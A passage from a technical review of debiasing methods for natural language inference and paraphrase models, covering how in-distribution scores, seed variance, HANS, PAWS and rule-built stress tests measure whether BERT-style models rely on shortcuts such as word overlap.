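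Curriculum debiasing starts with examples that the shortcut solves and shifts away from them, whereas Utama and colleagues start with strong pressure against the shortcut and relax it by weakening the biased model over time. Lee and colleagues argue that shortcut-consistent examples also teach real features of the task, and that a model with those features learns the harder examples more easily. Curriculum debiasing doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but its scores depend on the assumption that BERT-Tiny succeeds through shortcuts and not because a pair is easy. *EDGE* (2025), another recent method, works with both full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning and needs neither predefined shortcut types nor shortcut labels.

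## What the in-distribution score measures

Some of these methods lower a model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training source, and papers on debiasing often treat that drop as a trade-off for robustness. How much the drop matters depends on what the in-distribution (ID) score measures. Researchers usually make an ID test by setting aside part of one large set of examples. The test pairs therefore come from the same annotators working under the same instructions, and the same clues predict the same labels at about the same rates as in the training set. If "nobody" predicts contradiction in the training set, it also does in the test set, so a model that has learned this clue scores higher.

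The ID score is an average over shortcut-consistent and shortcut-conflicting pairs, weighted by how common each kind is. If w is the share of shortcut-consistent pairs,

ID accuracy = w · a_consistent + (1 − w) · a_conflicting,

where each a is the model's accuracy on that kind of pair. Suppose that 95% of the test pairs are shortcut-consistent and a model gets 90% of them right, but only 10% of the shortcut-conflicting ones. Its score is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A debiasing method then raises accuracy on the conflicting pairs from 10% to 50%. That is a huge improvement, but the score goes up by only 2 points, to 88%. If accuracy on the consistent pairs slips from 90% to 87.9% at the same time, the score is back at 86%.

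On a test where half the pairs conflict with the shortcut, as in HANS, the original model would score 50% and the debiased one 69%, though both get the same score on the ID test. In this example, a model could score 86% on the ID test with any accuracy from 0% to 100% on the conflicting pairs, if its accuracy on the consistent pairs fell correspondingly from 90.5% to 85.3%.

In MNLI, exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut are far rarer than 5%. If they are as rare in the matched development set as in the training set, only six or seven of its 9,815 pairs are exceptions. A model that went from getting all of them wrong to all of them right would gain about 0.07 points, well below the sampling error of about 0.4 points for a score near 84% on a set of that size.

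### Equal on MNLI, far apart on HANS

Ordinary training already produces models that score nearly the same on the ID test but differ on other tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and made three passes over the same data, so the runs differed only in the random starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training pairs. On the matched development set, which was not used in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs in that set.

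On HANS, all the models did well where the shortcut gives the right label. On non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor"), accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

Other failures occurred in every run. No run got more than 4% right on passive pairs such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge". So some errors come with the training data, while others depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The MNLI score does not reveal either kind of error.

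The runs seem to settle into distinct solutions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) averaged the weights of pairs of McCoy's 100 models in varying proportions. The MNLI loss of the averaged models stayed low throughout when the two originals behaved alike on HANS, but rose in the middle when they behaved differently. Grouping the models by these rises in loss gave two clusters. Models in the larger cluster handled rearranged words better but were more prone to another shortcut, which treats any complete clause inside the premise as entailed. BERT models fine-tuned on QQP also formed clusters, which predicted their accuracy on PAWS, and longer training moved only the models near a boundary between clusters.

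Juneja and colleagues report that the two MNLI clusters also differ in ID score, so the score gives some information about which solution a run found. But the full range of ID scores is 1.2 points, about the size of the differences that debiasing papers discuss.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment with BERT Large, varying the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. It fine-tuned each of five pretrained models 20 times. Matched MNLI scores ran from 83.4% to 84.4%. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores, which would be 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, was 0.07. MNLI scores correlated more strongly, at 0.40 to 0.43, with scores on MNLI pairs containing added spelling errors. The pretraining seed also had a systematic effect, so anyone who starts from a single public copy of BERT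 will see only part of the spread in scores.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models on SNLI and MNLI together, with ten seeds each. BERT-base averaged 84.7% on MNLI and 62.3% on HANS. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with ten times as much pretraining text, averaged 90.0% and 75.9%. Ranking the six large pretrained models by MNLI score gives the same order as ranking them by HANS score, except for one swap. The ID score may therefore be a fair guide to which pretrained model is better, though six models is a small sample. It is a poor guide to which run of the same model is better.

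Zhou and colleagues also found that most of the instability on sets like HANS comes from pairs so alike that a model's answers to them change together. HANS has 30,000 pairs built from a small number of templates, so it provides far fewer than 30,000 independent observations. An overall HANS score is therefore noisier than the size of the set suggests. This noise doesn't account for the gap between 0% and 66% on subject-object swaps, because a model that fails every such pair has learned something different from one that gets most of them right.

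Later work found the same with newer models and in other fields. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), Zhang and Pavlick took a Llama-2-7B already fine-tuned on nearly all of MNLI and trained it on more pairs. Its MNLI score barely changed, while its HANS score dropped noticeably, but the drop was too uneven for them to draw a conclusion. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the data order or the starting weights left ID accuracy unchanged but often changed accuracy on shifted data by 10% or more, and in the extreme case by over 90%. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), researchers adapted a speech language model with six seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training source and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, another collection of recordings. The seed with the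 best score on the training source had the worst score on Common Voice.

ID scores are not always this steady. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that over 1,000 fine-tuning runs on MRPC, a small paraphrase corpus, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. The difference between two single runs of BERT-base therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 over five seeds on RTE, a small inference dataset, or a standard deviation of more than 4 points. On datasets this small, a one-point ID loss from a debiasing method means little unless it holds up over many runs.

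### Why debiasing can lower the score

A model that stops using a shortcut loses some correct guesses on in-distribution data, where the shortcut predicts the label. Debiasing also reduces the training signal, because the examples a method down-weights contain ordinary evidence about the task as well as the shortcut.

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues measured how debiasing affects in-distribution accuracy. They trained BERT-base on MNLI with learned-mixin, product of experts and their own method, confidence regularization. Confidence regularization softens the training target on pairs that a shortcut solves, instead of reducing the influence of those pairs. All three methods used the same biased model, built on word-overlap features. The paper reports means and standard deviations over five runs.

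| Training | MNLI, matched development set | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 61.1 ± 1.1 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.0 ± 0.2 | 64.9 ± 2.4 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 69.2 ± 2.6 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 ± 0.1 | 69.1 ± 1.2 |

Product of experts gained about 8 points on HANS and lost 1.5 on MNLI. Confidence regularization made the same gain on HANS and lost nothing on MNLI. (Utama and colleagues put the gain at 7 points in their text, but the averages differ by 8.) Learned-mixin lost little on MNLI and gained less than half as much on HANS. It may have been at a disadvantage, because HANS has no development set for tuning the method's entropy penalty and Utama and colleagues kept the default.

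Part of the HANS gain did not depend on identifying shortcuts. When Utama and colleagues trained the model on the teacher's outputs without adjusting for the shortcut, HANS accuracy still rose to 64.4%, so softer targets appear to help on their own. MNLI accuracy was 84.6%.

They then found that the loss in MNLI accuracy from product of experts came largely from the down-weighted examples. When they put the biased model back into the ensemble at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to the BERT baseline, and HANS accuracy fell back to its old level.

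They repeated the comparison with a hypothesis-only biased model and tested on the hard part of MNLI, the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The scores below are for the matched test set and come from one run per method, because submissions to the test server were limited. The last column is an estimate of accuracy on the easy part, calculated from the other two scores and the size of the hard part. The hard part is about 46% of the test, because Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got 53.9% of the matched pairs right.

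| Training | Whole test | Hard part | Easy part (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6 | 76.8 | 91 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.1 | 78.3 | 89 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 79.8 | 85 |
| Learned-mixin | 79.5 | 79.2 | 80 |

Every method gained accuracy on the hard part of the test and lost more on the easy part. Product of experts gained 3 points on the hard part and lost about 6 on the easy part. The two parts are nearly the same size, so its total accuracy fell. Learned-mixin ended up about equally accurate on both parts. Confidence regularization kept the most accuracy on the whole test but gained the least on the hard part.

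The trade-off was worse on QQP, where all three methods lost ID accuracy. Word-overlap features alone are enough to classify almost 80% of the QQP training pairs correctly, and the biased model is right with a confidence above 0.8 on 53% of all pairs, compared with 12% on MNLI. Confidence regularization therefore makes most QQP targets close to uniform, so the model learns little from them. Accuracy on duplicate questions fell from 88.4% to 85.0% with confidence regularization, 80.8% with product of experts and 77.5% with learned-mixin, while accuracy on non-duplicates hardly changed. On the non-duplicates in PAWS, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 19.8%, 49.9% and 51.7%, respectively, so confidence regularization again lost the least ID accuracy and gained the least.

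Restoring influence to the down-weighted examples recovers some ID accuracy but reduces the gains on stress tests. In their work on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues used a biased model that captures several shortcuts at once and so down-weights more pairs. With this model, product of experts scored 80.7% on MNLI, compared with 84.5% for the baseline. When they gradually weakened the biased model during training, the MNLI score rose to 81.9%, but HANS accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.8%. On QQP, they used reweighting and varied how close the pairs came to full weight by the end of training. The gain on PAWS was smaller when the final weights were closer to full weight, and it disappeared when the pairs ended at full weight.

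These methods assume that the main model would treat the down-weighted pairs as the biased model does. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this assumption in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI normally and trained two biased models, a hypothesis-only BERT and a very small BERT. For each validation pair that both the main model and a biased model got right, they removed one word at a time and recorded how much the score of the correct label dropped. This gave a profile of the words each model relied on. Two annotators judged 250 pairs per setting and found that dissimilar profiles usually meant the models had relied on different evidence.

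The main model relied on different words from the biased model in about 32% of these pairs, or between a sixth and a fifth of the whole validation set, whichever biased model Amirkhani and Pilehvar used. In one of their examples, the biased model picked contradiction because of "never", while the main model also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. They conclude that down-weighting such pairs wastes data. With the hypothesis-only model, the differences were most common among entailments. On contradictions, the main model mostly relied on the same cues as the biased one, so down-weighting may be better justified there.

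They acknowledge that a main model using different words may rely on a different shortcut. They also did not retrain a model with these pairs at full weight, so it is unknown how much ID accuracy this would preserve or whether the shortcut would come back.

### Lost ability or lost advantage

A drop in the ID score can mean that the model has become worse at the task. Utama and colleagues argue in *Mind the Trade-off* that a model which has learned to reason better should keep its accuracy on the examples the baseline already got right, even when those examples contain a clue to the label. For example, one MNLI pair has the premise "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me". The word "never" is a clue to the label, but it also makes the two sentences contradict each other, so a model that understands them can label the pair correctly without relying on annotators'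 habits. If the baseline gets this pair right and the debiased model gets it wrong, the debiased model has lost an ability it should have kept.

The drop can also mean that the baseline's score was too high. On this view, BERT's real ability at inference is closer to the 77% it gets on the hard part of MNLI than to the 85% it gets on the whole test, and a method that lowers accuracy on the easy part toward accuracy on the hard part makes the score a better measure of that ability. The experiment with the restored biased model supports this, because adding a crude overlap classifier would not have brought MNLI accuracy back to the baseline if product of experts had damaged the model in some general way.

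That experiment is inconclusive, though, because word overlap is evidence for entailment as well as a shortcut, so some of what the overlap classifier puts back may be legitimate evidence. Learned-mixin's near-equal scores are also ambiguous. A model that did not use the clues would lose its special advantage on easy pairs, but so would a model that had learned to lower the probability of whichever label the clue suggests, which is a known side effect of combining a main model with a biased one.

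Confidence regularization is the best evidence that some of the in-distribution (ID) loss is avoidable, since it matched product of experts on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. Accuracy counts only the top label, however, so a model could keep the shortcut as a mild preference and still get the easy pairs right with less confidence. The confidence-regularized model was less overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 5.4 points on matched MNLI, against 9.0 for the baseline. But on non-entailed HANS pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, it got 43.0% right, compared with 36.0% for product of experts and 5.6% for the baseline. At least on these pairs, it kept no more of the shortcut than product of experts did, although both models still got more than half of them wrong. On QQP and with the hypothesis-only shortcut, its smaller ID loss did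 come with a smaller gain.

A more direct way to separate the two readings of the drop would be to take the test pairs that the baseline gets right and the debiased model gets wrong, and rewrite each to remove the clue but keep the label, for example by expressing a contradiction without a negation word. If the baseline still gets the rewritten pair right, its answer didn't depend on the clue, and the debiased model has lost a real ability. If the baseline now fails, its original answer did depend on the clue. Amirkhani and Pilehvar's word-removal test is a rough version of this, and its results suggest that both cases are common.

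Two further controls would help. One is an ordinary model trained on a random subset of the data, with enough left out to match the training signal that down-weighting removes. If it loses as much ID accuracy as the debiased model, the cause is less data. The other is a fresh set of human labels for the disputed pairs, from people who read both sentences. Where they disagree with the dataset's label, a model that matches that label may only be reproducing how the original annotator wrote, so losing the pair doesn't mean the debiased model is worse at the task.

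## Stress tests and out-of-distribution challenge sets

The pairs on which a shortcut fails are rare, so they have little effect on an in-distribution score, and researchers build separate test sets of such pairs. Some append a phrase to ordinary test pairs, some generate new sentences from templates, and some keep only the pairs that a weak classifier gets wrong. What a good or bad score means depends on how the test set was built.

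### Stress tests made by rule

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined a sample of 100 matched MNLI pairs that the strongest sentence-encoder model of the time, which turns each sentence into a vector, had got wrong. Word overlap seemed to cause 29% of the mistakes and negation words 13%, while 26% had no visible cause. The researchers then wrote rules that generate large numbers of pairs for six kinds of mistake. The last column of the table gives the same model's accuracy on each test, compared with 74.2% on ordinary matched pairs.

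| Test | Rule | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replace a word with its antonym | "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story" (contradiction) | 15.1% |
| Numbers | Change or qualify a number in a sentence from an algebra problem | Tim has 350 pounds of cement / Tim has less than 750 pounds (entailment) | 21.2% |
| Word overlap | Append "and true is true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" | 47.2% |
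| Negation | Append "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" | 39.5% |
| Length mismatch | Append "and true is true" to the premise five times | A long premise with an unchanged hypothesis | 48.2% |
| Spelling | Swap two letters of a hypothesis word, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard | "at teh movie" | 51.1% |

The appended phrases are always true, so they cannot change the correct label. People might still find the sentences confusing, so Naik and colleagues asked three annotators to label samples. Their labels matched the original ones for 91% of the overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, about the usual level of agreement on MNLI. The antonym labels are a little less reliable, since fewer than two of the three annotators accepted "contradiction" for 14% of a sample.

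The stress tests do not always cause the errors their names suggest. The word "not" in the negation test should draw models towards contradiction, but false contradictions did not increase, and the models answered neutral much more often. Naik and colleagues think this is because the extra words lower the overlap between the two sentences, and models treat low overlap as a sign of neutral. On the overlap test, wrong neutral answers made up 43% to 86% of each model's errors, compared with 33% to 39% on ordinary pairs. The negation test therefore seems to measure mostly the same weakness as the overlap test.

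The antonym and number tests mislead models in the opposite direction. Changing one word leaves the two sentences almost identical, so a model that relies on word overlap predicts entailment. These false entailment predictions made up about 86% of the errors on antonyms and, for the two models examined most closely, 78% of the errors on numbers.

A low score also doesn't show whether a model is unable to do what the test requires or has never seen similar examples. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) try to separate these explanations by fine-tuning the model on a few examples like those in the test. If the score recovers and MNLI accuracy holds, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If the score does not move, the model itself probably has a weakness. If the score rises but MNLI accuracy falls, the new examples probably contain patterns that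 conflict with MNLI.

They found all three outcomes with ESIM and an older model that ignores word order. On the overlap and negation tests, training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap, and its MNLI accuracy stayed high. Extra training barely helped on the spelling and length tests. On the numbers test, 100 examples closed ESIM's whole gap, but its MNLI accuracy fell substantially.

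A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules score over 80% on the number test. One clue arises because the test makes neutral pairs by reversing entailed pairs. Liu and colleagues report that 35% of the pairs contain "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis and that 95% of those are neutral. (By the rules of the test, the phrase should be in the premise of a neutral pair, but it is just as strong a clue there.) The antonym test has a simpler flaw, because every pair is a contradiction and a model that always gives that answer scores 100%.

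Retraining can also raise a model's stress-test score without making it robust to similar changes. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple model on MNLI plus a copy of every training pair with "and false is not true" appended. Its accuracy on the negation test reached 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary pairs. When the test used "and green is not red" instead, accuracy fell to 49.0%. The model had learned to ignore one phrase, whereas a person would ignore any irrelevant addition.

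In *FairFlow*, Cheng and Amiri use the MNLI stress tests and apply "the same approach" to QQP. Appending a phrase such as "and true is true" to a statement does not change whether the statement is true, so the MNLI label should stay the same. QQP lacks this logical guarantee because a question is neither true nor false. "Can a bad person become good and true is true?" is an odd question, and whether it duplicates the original is a matter of judgement. The test still seems a fair way to check whether a model ignores noise.

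Their third task is relation extraction with PGR, a dataset about links between genes and human phenotypes (observable traits or symptoms). No rule for altering the text would preserve the label, so they build the stress test by selecting the test examples in which both the gene and the phenotype appear fewer than five times in the training set. Memorising which names go together gives a model little help on these examples. This is a reasonable test of memorisation, but it doesn't cover overlap, negation or spelling, and rare names may be harder for other reasons too.

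A column headed "stress" can therefore combine quite different tests. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the scores Cheng and Amiri report for the different types of stress test average 60.1, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points.

### HANS

HANS targets three versions of the word-overlap shortcut, each a special case of the one before. The broadest, lexical overlap, is the rule already described. The subsequence version applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent version only when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. McCoy and colleagues made sure that the pairs for one version do not also fit a narrower one.

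| Version of the shortcut | Pair where it is right | Pair where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor / The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer / Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced / The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran / The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist / The actor slept |

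For each version, they wrote five templates in which the shortcut is right and five in which it is wrong, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. In one template, the premise is "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis is "The N2 V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. They chose the vocabulary so that almost any noun makes sense with any verb, because otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" on plausibility alone. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the templates need. These controls make it less likely that a model fails because of strange content or unknown verbs.

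HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, so the predictions of a model trained on MNLI must be converted. McCoy and colleagues take the model's most probable label and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Another option is to add the neutral and contradiction probabilities. If a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, the first procedure predicts entailment, while the second predicts non-entailment with probability 0.60. McCoy and colleagues found little difference between the two procedures, because their models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability. Some debiasing methods deliberately make a model less confident, so the choice may matter more for debiased models than it did for theirs.

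Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, so the total score is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and very different models can get the same total. He and colleagues report F1 for each class, which is enough to calculate the accuracies because the classes are the same size. The table shows the calculated accuracies for BERT on the lexical-overlap part.

| Training | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Total |
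|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99% | 4% | 52% |
| Deleting every training pair that a bag-of-words classifier gets right | 3% | 98% | 50% |
| DRiFt with a hypothesis-only biased model | 96% | 69% | 83% |

The first two models have almost the same total, but one answers entailment nearly every time and the other almost never does. Deletion replaced the shortcut with its opposite, and the total alone would not show this. The split also matters for moderate gains. A total of 70% could come from 98% and 42%, where much of the shortcut remains, or from 70% and 70%, where the model has stopped following the shortcut but has become worse on easy pairs.

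The class scores are averages over templates. For sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT recognised 49% of the time that the premise does not entail "The doctor resigned", but 0% of the time that it does not entail "The lawyer danced".

A high HANS score does not prove that a model has learned how word order affects meaning. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates to the MNLI training set, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. To test whether the models had memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues withheld some types of pair from the added data. BERT handled some withheld types well, including sentences that begin with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably". On entailed passives ("The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer"), its accuracy fell to 0%. The added data still contained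 non-entailed passives, from which BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. The augmented BERT did improve on a separate set of comparisons ("the cat is nastier than the dog"), greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones, so some of what it learned was general.

### PAWS and the hard subsets

PAWS applies a similar idea to paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues made its high-overlap pairs with a program that tags each word or phrase in a sentence with its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation. The program then refills the resulting pattern with the same words, using a language model to find the most natural new order. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York".

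Swapping words mostly produces non-paraphrases, so they also translated sentences from Wikipedia into German and back, which tends to keep the meaning while changing the word order or a few words. They skipped this step for the Quora questions because the translation models did poorly on them.

Annotators then corrected or rejected ungrammatical sentences, and five others judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of the five agreed. They excluded, for example, a pair of questions asking why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the reverse, because only three of the five annotators considered them different. The labels in PAWS are therefore more reliable than labels assigned by a rule alone.

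The Quora part of PAWS has 11,988 training pairs and only 677 pairs for evaluation, all from questions in QQP's development and test sets. For a score near 50%, the sampling error on 677 pairs is about 1.9 points, so a difference of two or three points between methods is weak evidence that one is better. The six models trained on QQP all scored below 40%. BERT's 33.5% is close to the share of paraphrases in the Quora part, 31.3%, as we would expect if it answered "duplicate" almost every time.

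Adding the PAWS training pairs to QQP raised BERT's PAWS accuracy to 85.0% and left its QQP accuracy at 90.5%. A model that ignores word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS. Under the interpretation used by Liu, Schwartz and Smith, BERT failed because of its training data, while the simpler model failed because of its own limitations. A PAWS score therefore tests generalization only if the model has not trained on PAWS pairs.

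As with HANS, a single PAWS score can obscure opposite changes in the two classes. In their work on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues report separate F1 scores for duplicates and non-duplicates. The BERT baseline scored 48.7 on duplicates and 17.6 on non-duplicates. Reweighting with a biased model not designed around word overlap raised the non-duplicate score to 69.9 and lowered the duplicate score to 43.7. Some of the gain on non-duplicates came from answering "not a duplicate" more often, including on real duplicates.

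Hard subsets are built from existing test pairs. Gururangan and colleagues used a classifier's errors to select the pairs, while *HypoNLI* (2020) uses a more explicit rule. It lists word patterns that strongly predict a label, and counts a test pair as hard if its patterns point to the wrong one. In one such pair, the premise describes a bare-chested man with his head and arm in a toilet seat ring, and the hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The correct label is entailment, but in the dataset "no" occurs with contradiction 82.7% of the time and "his way" with neutral 82.4% of the time.

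Which pairs count as hard depends on the classifier or list used to select them. Utama and colleagues split the MNLI development set into easy and hard parts twice, once with an overlap classifier and once with a hypothesis-only classifier. They then tested ten biased models, each trained on a small random sample of MNLI. The models scored 56% to 59% on the pairs that the overlap classifier got wrong and 48% to 50% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, far below their scores on the matching easy parts. The models had therefore learned both shortcuts, but the two hard parts contain different pairs and can be used to find different mistakes.

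Another drawback of selecting pairs by a classifier's errors is that the clue points to a wrong label on every pair in the subset. Ruling out that label and guessing between the other two is right half the time, compared with a third of the time when guessing among all three. A model that has learned to avoid the label a clue suggests can therefore score higher on the hard subset without understanding the sentences any better. Its accuracy on the easy subset would fall, so the two scores need to be read together.

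### How the sets differ

Cheng and Actually Amiri list the tests of Naik and colleagues under "stress" and both HANS and PAWS under "out-of-distribution". The boundary is partly a convention. The Quora part of PAWS consists of existing questions with their words rearranged, so it resembles a stress test. The antonym stress test also tests for the same error as HANS. The table compares the sets by source and by the wrong answer each is likely to produce.

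| Set | Source of the pairs | Typical wrong answer of a model that uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Appended phrases | MNLI pairs with extra words | Neutral, because overlap is low |
| Antonyms | MNLI sentences with one word replaced | Entailment, because overlap is high |
| HANS | New sentences from templates | Entailment, because overlap is complete |
| PAWS, Quora part | QQP questions with words rearranged | Duplicate, because overlap is high |
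| Hard subsets | Unaltered test pairs, selected by rule | Whatever label the hypothesis suggests |

McCoy and colleagues point out that the word-overlap stress test lowers the overlap between premise and hypothesis, whereas in HANS every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. A model could therefore do well on one test and fail the other.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, call all such sets adversarial. They sort them by where the shortcut lies, how the makers obtained the pairs and which ability the sets test. They also trained ten models three times each and measured how scores on the sets correlate. Scores on HANS correlated most strongly with scores on a set of pairs with misleading word clues and a set in which premise and hypothesis are swapped. Their correlation with scores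 on a set of antonyms and synonyms was low. The ten models range from ones older than BERT to RoBERTa-large, so part of any correlation reflects that some models are better overall.

In their debiasing experiments, they trained BERT-base on MNLI using product of experts with a biased model built on overlap features. This raised the HANS score from 63.8% to 71.0%, but lowered the score from 73.9% to 70.1% on a set that they describe in the same way as the hard pairs of *HypoNLI*, and from 72.2% to 71.4% on the hard part of SNLI. Reweighting with a biased model that uses only sentence length had the opposite effect, raising the score on the *HypoNLI*-style pairs to 75.2% and lowering the HANS score to 56.9%. Which method appears to work therefore depends on which of these two sets is used for testing.

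### Debiased models on HANS and on the stress tests

He et al. ran the same debiased models on both stress tests and challenge sets. They trained three models on MNLI with DRiFt, each with three different biased models, and reported F1 for every label. They focused on the overlap and negation stress tests, citing the finding that failures there come from the training data. A debiasing method should be able to fix such failures. The table gives the results for BERT, and its HANS column lists results on non-entailed pairs for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent, in that order.

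| Biased model | HANS, non-entailment | Negation test, entailment | Overlap test, entailment | Overlap test, neutral | Antonym test, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 7.8 / 0.4 / 11.9 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 59.4 | 66.0 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.8 / 23.7 / 40.8 | 7.3 | 27.5 | 59.1 | 75.4 |
| Bag of words | 75.2 / 29.5 / 40.3 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 56.6 | 75.3 |
| Hand-made features | 70.9 / 41.2 / 61.0 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 57.4 | 76.0 |

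On HANS, every biased model brought gains of 23 to 72 points. On the appended-phrase tests, the gains on entailment were at most 15.5 points, and two of the three debiased models did worse than the baseline on the overlap test. On the negation test, the baseline got only 2.4% of the entailed pairs right, and the best debiased model still got most of them wrong.

The other two models fared worse. When debiased with a bag-of-words biased model, the model that ignores word order dropped from 47.3 to 21.4 on contradictions in the negation test and from 55.3 to 39.5 on neutral pairs. ESIM improved from 12.0 to 32.7 on entailment in the same test but lost about 10 points on contradiction. He and colleagues write that all debiased models improved on entailment, but in their results, 6 of the 18 entailment scores across the three models and two tests fell.

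They give two reasons for the weak results. First, appending a phrase not only breaks the link between a feature and the label but also produces a kind of sentence the model has never seen, and debiasing doesn't protect against that. In support, they note that the biased model with overlap and negation features did not do much worse on these tests than on ordinary MNLI pairs. If the tests had only reversed the shortcut, that model's accuracy should have collapsed, as it did on HANS. Second, training against a bag-of-words model also discards useful information, which hurts most in a model with little capacity to learn anything else.

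The antonym results support the first reason. The antonym test is also a stress test, but its sentences look ordinary and the overlap shortcut predicts entailment, as on HANS. All three debiased versions of BERT gained 9 to 10 F1 points on it. Because the test has only one correct label, F1 can easily be converted to accuracy, and the gain corresponds to a rise from about 49% to about 61%. He and colleagues suggest that the gain is a by-product of concentrating on examples that surface clues cannot solve. Results for the weaker models were mixed, and ESIM with the bag-of-words biased model lost 8 points.

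Debiasing against overlap thus helped on a test where high overlap is misleading, but much less on tests that add irrelevant words. Ignoring irrelevant words is a different ability, and training on ordinary MNLI pairs does little to develop it.

### Choosing settings with the test in view

A challenge set measures generalization only if the method was not designed around it. A warning comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examines research on VQA-CP, a dataset made by regrouping the examples of an older one so that the usual answer to a type of question differs between training and test. For example, if "yes" is the common training answer to questions that start in a certain way, "no" tends to be the common test answer.

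Most published methods relied on knowing about this reversal, whether or not their inventors intended it. Many also chose their settings by the score on the test set, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. To show that a program can score well without using the image, Teney and colleagues wrote one that guesses at random based on the type of question, favouring the answers that were rare in training. It got 83% on yes/no questions, while the best published method in their comparison got 73%. On number questions it got 49%, compared with 31%. On held-out examples from the training distribution it did much worse than guessing by the ordinary frequencies, and on all other questions it scored almost zero.

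They also tested a more conventional method, which penalises a model for answering correctly when it receives a random image. Raising the penalty strength from 5 to 12 increased the overall test score from 51.2% to 55.4% but lowered accuracy on held-out training data from 59.3% to 54.2%. Test accuracy on the questions that are hard to guess also fell slightly, so the whole gain came from yes/no and number questions, and choosing the strength by overall test score would have selected the worse model.

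Teney and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The same risk exists in NLI, where Clark and colleagues, for example, tuned their entropy penalty on the test sets. Researchers can also use knowledge of the test to design the biased model. According to Liu, Zheng and colleagues, the overlap features of Clark and colleagues include whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of it. Those are the definitions of two of the three shortcuts in HANS. The hand-made features of He and colleagues come from the error analysis behind the stress tests. A gain on HANS from such a method shows that it can remove a shortcut that someone has described exactly, but is weak evidence that it can remove shortcuts nobody has described.

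HANS is harder to game than VQA-CP in one respect, because half of its pairs follow the shortcut. A model that reverses the shortcut, as the deletion baseline did, gains accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails but loses as much on the pairs where it works. Hard subsets and the antonym test lack this safeguard.

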